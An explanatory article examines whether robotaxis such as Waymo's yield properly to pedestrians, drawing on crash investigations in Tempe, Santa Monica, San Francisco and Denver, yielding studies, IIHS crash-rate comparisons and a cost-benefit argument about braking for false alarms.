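Volvo, which built the car, simulated what would have happened with its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off whenever its own software was driving. In the simulation, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The braking might therefore have saved her, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors and so probably overstates the benefit.

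### A child near a school in Santa Monica

The pedestrian also lacked priority in a crash on 23 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl during the morning drop-off at a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV ahead. She fell when the Waymo hit her, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

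Because the child was crossing away from any crosswalk, California law required her to yield to a vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. The law still required the car to take due care for her safety. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. The agency also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area.

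Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the crash as evidence that its system works. Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The comparison is plausible. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², starting about 0.3 seconds earlier reduces the impact speed from 14 mph to 6 mph. A computer that is already monitoring the right spot could easily start braking that much sooner than a person.

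But the comparison starts with both drivers at 17 mph, and NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going that fast. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, a reduction of at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so the car would have stopped just before reaching the girl. An attentive human driver at 15 mph would probably still have hit her, at 10 to 12 mph. Waymo's quicker reaction might therefore have prevented the crash if the car had been going slightly slower.

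These figures are approximate, and no rule clearly required the car to drive at 15 mph. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding 15 mph before it left the slower zone. That is possible, but the car had just turned a corner and may have been speeding up. If it started braking about 4 m before the impact, it could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 mph before braking. The car's speed record would settle whether it broke the 15 mph limit.

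Even if the car never exceeded the speed limit, the duty of care may have required it to go slower. A line of cars outside a school at drop-off time makes it likely that a child will get out of one, so a careful driver would slow down before seeing the girl.

The NTSB hadn't determined the cause of the collision when it published its preliminary findings in March. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the collision was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records.

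### A toddler in a San Francisco crosswalk

On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father, Ben Fisher. They were in a crosswalk, so California law required drivers to yield to them.

In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), the father, Fisher, says a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began moving into the intersection just as his daughter stumbled. He says he rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believes the car could easily have killed her. Waymo says its sensors had detected both of them and the car had stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it.

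The car stopped with 4 m to spare, so it was physically able to stop in time. The dispute is about whether it would have done so if Fisher hadn't intervened. He noticed the car's signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would stop. The car's records should show whether it began braking before or after he moved the stroller. As far as is known, Waymo hasn't published them, and a passenger's separate report to the company isn't public either.

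Both accounts could be mostly true. The car may have started to move, detected that the girl was still in the crosswalk and stopped as intended, while Fisher saw only a car coming towards his child. The car would not have violated the crosswalk formula from earlier, because it apparently never drove on to the crosswalk. But yielding means the person with priority doesn't have to change speed or direction, and Fisher felt he had to. Waiting until the crosswalk was clear would have taken a few more seconds and avoided the problem. Waymo says it is still working on how its cars communicate their movements to pedestrians.

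### Counting who gives way

A simple way to measure yielding is to have someone use the same crosswalk many times and count the drivers who stop. As described earlier, human drivers yielded less than a third of the time in the later Las Vegas study but more than 80% of the time in Austin.

The methods and the crossings differed too, so a robotaxi's yielding rate would mean little without the rate for human drivers at the same crossing. The Washington Post ran a small test of Waymo's cars at a crosswalk in 2024, but no published count appears large enough to give a reliable rate for the fleet.

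*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be a much larger comparison, in which pedestrians gave way in 46.07% of encounters with automated vehicles and 37.15% of encounters with human-driven ones. These percentages don't come from recorded encounters, so they don't establish that automated cars push pedestrians into yielding more often.

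The researchers started with Argoverse 2, a collection of traffic recordings from six American cities. They found 411 near-misses between a pedestrian and the car that made the recordings, and 2,404 between a pedestrian and some other vehicle. They trained one simulated pedestrian on each set, then had both react to recorded vehicle movements. The percentages come from 29,934 simulated encounters of each kind.

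The "automated vehicle" is the recording car, which had visible sensors on its roof. Pedestrians may have taken it for a self-driving car, but the paper doesn't establish that software was driving it in each encounter. In the simulated encounters, the cars followed their recorded paths and couldn't respond to the simulated pedestrian. A car that "yielded" had slowed down in the original recording, perhaps for a red light.

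Pu and colleagues counted a pedestrian as yielding if the pedestrian slowed or stepped back while the car barely braked. They didn't check who had priority, so someone who waits on the far side of the road for a car with a green light counts the same as someone who jumps out of a car's way on a crosswalk.

Differences in speed may also explain much of the gap. The researchers sorted the encounters by the initial speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and they give figures for both kinds of vehicle in two of the groups:

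| Initial speeds | Pedestrian yielded, automated | Pedestrian yielded, human-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Slow car, fast pedestrian | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Fast car, slow pedestrian | 73.6% | 77.5% |

In both groups, pedestrians yielded slightly less often to the automated vehicle. The higher overall figure must therefore come from the other groups or from a different mix of speeds.

The recorded near-misses are fewer but provide better evidence about pedestrians. People moved at an average of 1.08 m/s near the recording car and 1.28 m/s near other vehicles, and they reacted sooner to the recording car's movements. They may have been more careful around a car covered in sensors, met it in different places, or reacted to more cautious driving. Filming crossings where both kinds of car pass, and noting who had priority each time, would help separate these explanations.

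### How few crashes and poor yielding can go together

Crash statistics are much more extensive. In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's vehicles had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which corresponds to a rate about 92% lower.

An independent comparison also favours Waymo, though it covers crashes of all kinds. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study of driverless cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

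Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

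This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often, but it doesn't show how well they yield to pedestrians. With only 64 crashes, any separate result for pedestrians would depend on very few cases. Teoh and colleagues also had to decide which reported crashes were serious enough to include, and judged that only 15% of those involving pedestrians might have been reported to the police. Their paper was still a preprint in July 2026.

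The IIHS researchers count a pedestrian crash only if the pedestrian was touched. The Tempe and Santa Monica crashes would both count, although the pedestrian did not have the right of way in either. The San Francisco incident would not count, even if Fisher's account is entirely correct.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so its figures include some in which its car did nothing wrong. In Dallas in August 2026, for example, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Including such cases is reasonable because it avoids arguments about fault, but a count of injuries doesn't measure how often a car failed to yield to someone with the right of way.

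A driver can fail to yield often and still rarely hit anyone, because most failures end with someone stopping. The invented numbers below show how this could work for a million encounters in which the pedestrian has priority:

| | Robotaxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to yield | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Share of failures that end in a collision | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected collisions | 0.3 | 1.5 |

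Here the robotaxi fails to yield twice as often as the human driver but has one fifth as many collisions. This could happen if it always detects the pedestrian, drives through a gap it calculates is large enough, and can still brake if the person keeps walking. A human driver's failures would sometimes happen while the driver was looking at a phone.

The pedestrian may also prevent the collision. When someone steps back from a car that should have stopped, no crash goes on the driver's record, but the person is still delayed and frightened, especially if they can't move quickly. An older person or a parent with a stroller may be unable to use a crossing where cars keep coming, even if nobody ever gets hurt there.

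Some of Waymo's injury reduction must come from good driving, since pedestrians would also step back from human drivers who failed to yield. But the company could publish how often its cars drive through a crosswalk while a pedestrian with priority is in it or has to stop for the car. Its sensors already record most of the necessary data, and this rate would become reliable after far fewer miles than an injury rate.

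### The cost of yielding too readily

On 27 August 2026, the day before the incident in San Francisco, an empty Waymo stopped at an intersection in Denver. The vehicle behind it also stopped, but a third vehicle hit that one and pushed it into the Waymo. Nobody was seriously injured. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that police cited the third vehicle's driver for following too closely.

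Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb and then crossed safely. Both human drivers said the car had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one told CBS they hadn't seen anyone crossing. There was no stop sign or painted crosswalk. Westword notes that Colorado drivers must also yield at unmarked crosswalks, but its summary of the law doesn't specify whether this covers a person still waiting at the kerb. The legal texts described earlier differ on this point.

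The police finding supports Waymo on the cause of the crash. The vehicle directly behind stopped in time, so the Waymo probably didn't brake too hard for an attentive driver to react. When two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the second avoids a crash if its driver reacts within the time gap between them. But the finding doesn't show that the stop was necessary. Waymo could help settle that by releasing its video of the pedestrian.

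Crashes of this kind also happen when the reason for stopping is clear. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14099*, a copy of a federal crash report, describes a crash in San Francisco in February 2026. A Waymo turning right on a green light slowed before a crosswalk for a pedestrian and was in a collision with an SUV. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14007* describes another crash that month, in which a Waymo moved off when its light turned green, stopped again for someone crossing, and was in a collision with a car. Neither report lists any injuries. Under the IIHS definition, neither these two crashes nor the one in Denver would count as pedestrian crashes.

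Early test cars may also have braked too much. The NTSB found that Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This is what one would expect if the cars braked too much, but it doesn't show that they did without a mileage figure and a comparison with human drivers.

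By contrast, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones. If Waymo's caution causes some of these crashes, that caution or something else about its cars seems to prevent at least as many. The reduction is smaller than for crashes overall, so being rear-ended makes up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers'. That could be a sign of unexpected braking, or it could mean that a careful driver can prevent most other crashes but has little control over the driver behind.

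### The case for more assertive driving

Yielding too readily causes problems besides rear-end crashes and delays. A car that stops for everyone near a kerb confuses people who don't intend to cross, and may end up in a standoff with a pedestrian who is waiting for it to go. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always give way, some may start stepping out in front of them, and may then do the same in front of a human driver who can't stop in time.

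More assertive driving could reduce all of these problems. A car that has priority and a clear view could hold a steady speed, which makes its movements easier to predict. A car that has waited at a crosswalk could set off promptly once the pedestrian has cleared its path.

Reducing needless stops may make the car less responsive to real hazards. Uber added its one-second pause to avoid braking for false alarms, but the pause left almost no time to brake for the woman in Tempe. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where sudden braking is less often necessary.

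A simple calculation shows why a car should tolerate many false alarms. Suppose that p is the probability that a person will step into the road, H is the harm of hitting them and N is the harm of a needless stop. Braking is the better choice if:

p × H > (1 − p) × N

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the chance of hitting a pedestrian without braking is above about 0.1%. On a busy street, a large share of the people on the sidewalk might meet that threshold, and a car that stopped for all of them would hardly move.

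The car can also slow down without stopping. Slowing from 25 to 20 mph past a crowded sidewalk delays the trip only slightly, gives the driver behind some warning, and shortens the stopping distance if someone steps out. In Santa Monica, a reduction of only 2 mph might have been enough. The car can then save hard braking for people who are moving into its path.

How assertive a car should be also depends on who has priority. A car with priority may lawfully drive on, limited mainly by the duty of care, but driving assertively when a pedestrian has priority puts pressure on someone who is entitled to cross. A car that edges towards an occupied crosswalk may save a second or two, but the pedestrian can't tell whether it is about to stop. Developers therefore have good reason to make their cars more assertive on open roads and at empty crossings first, and to keep the wait at occupied crosswalks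 unchanged.
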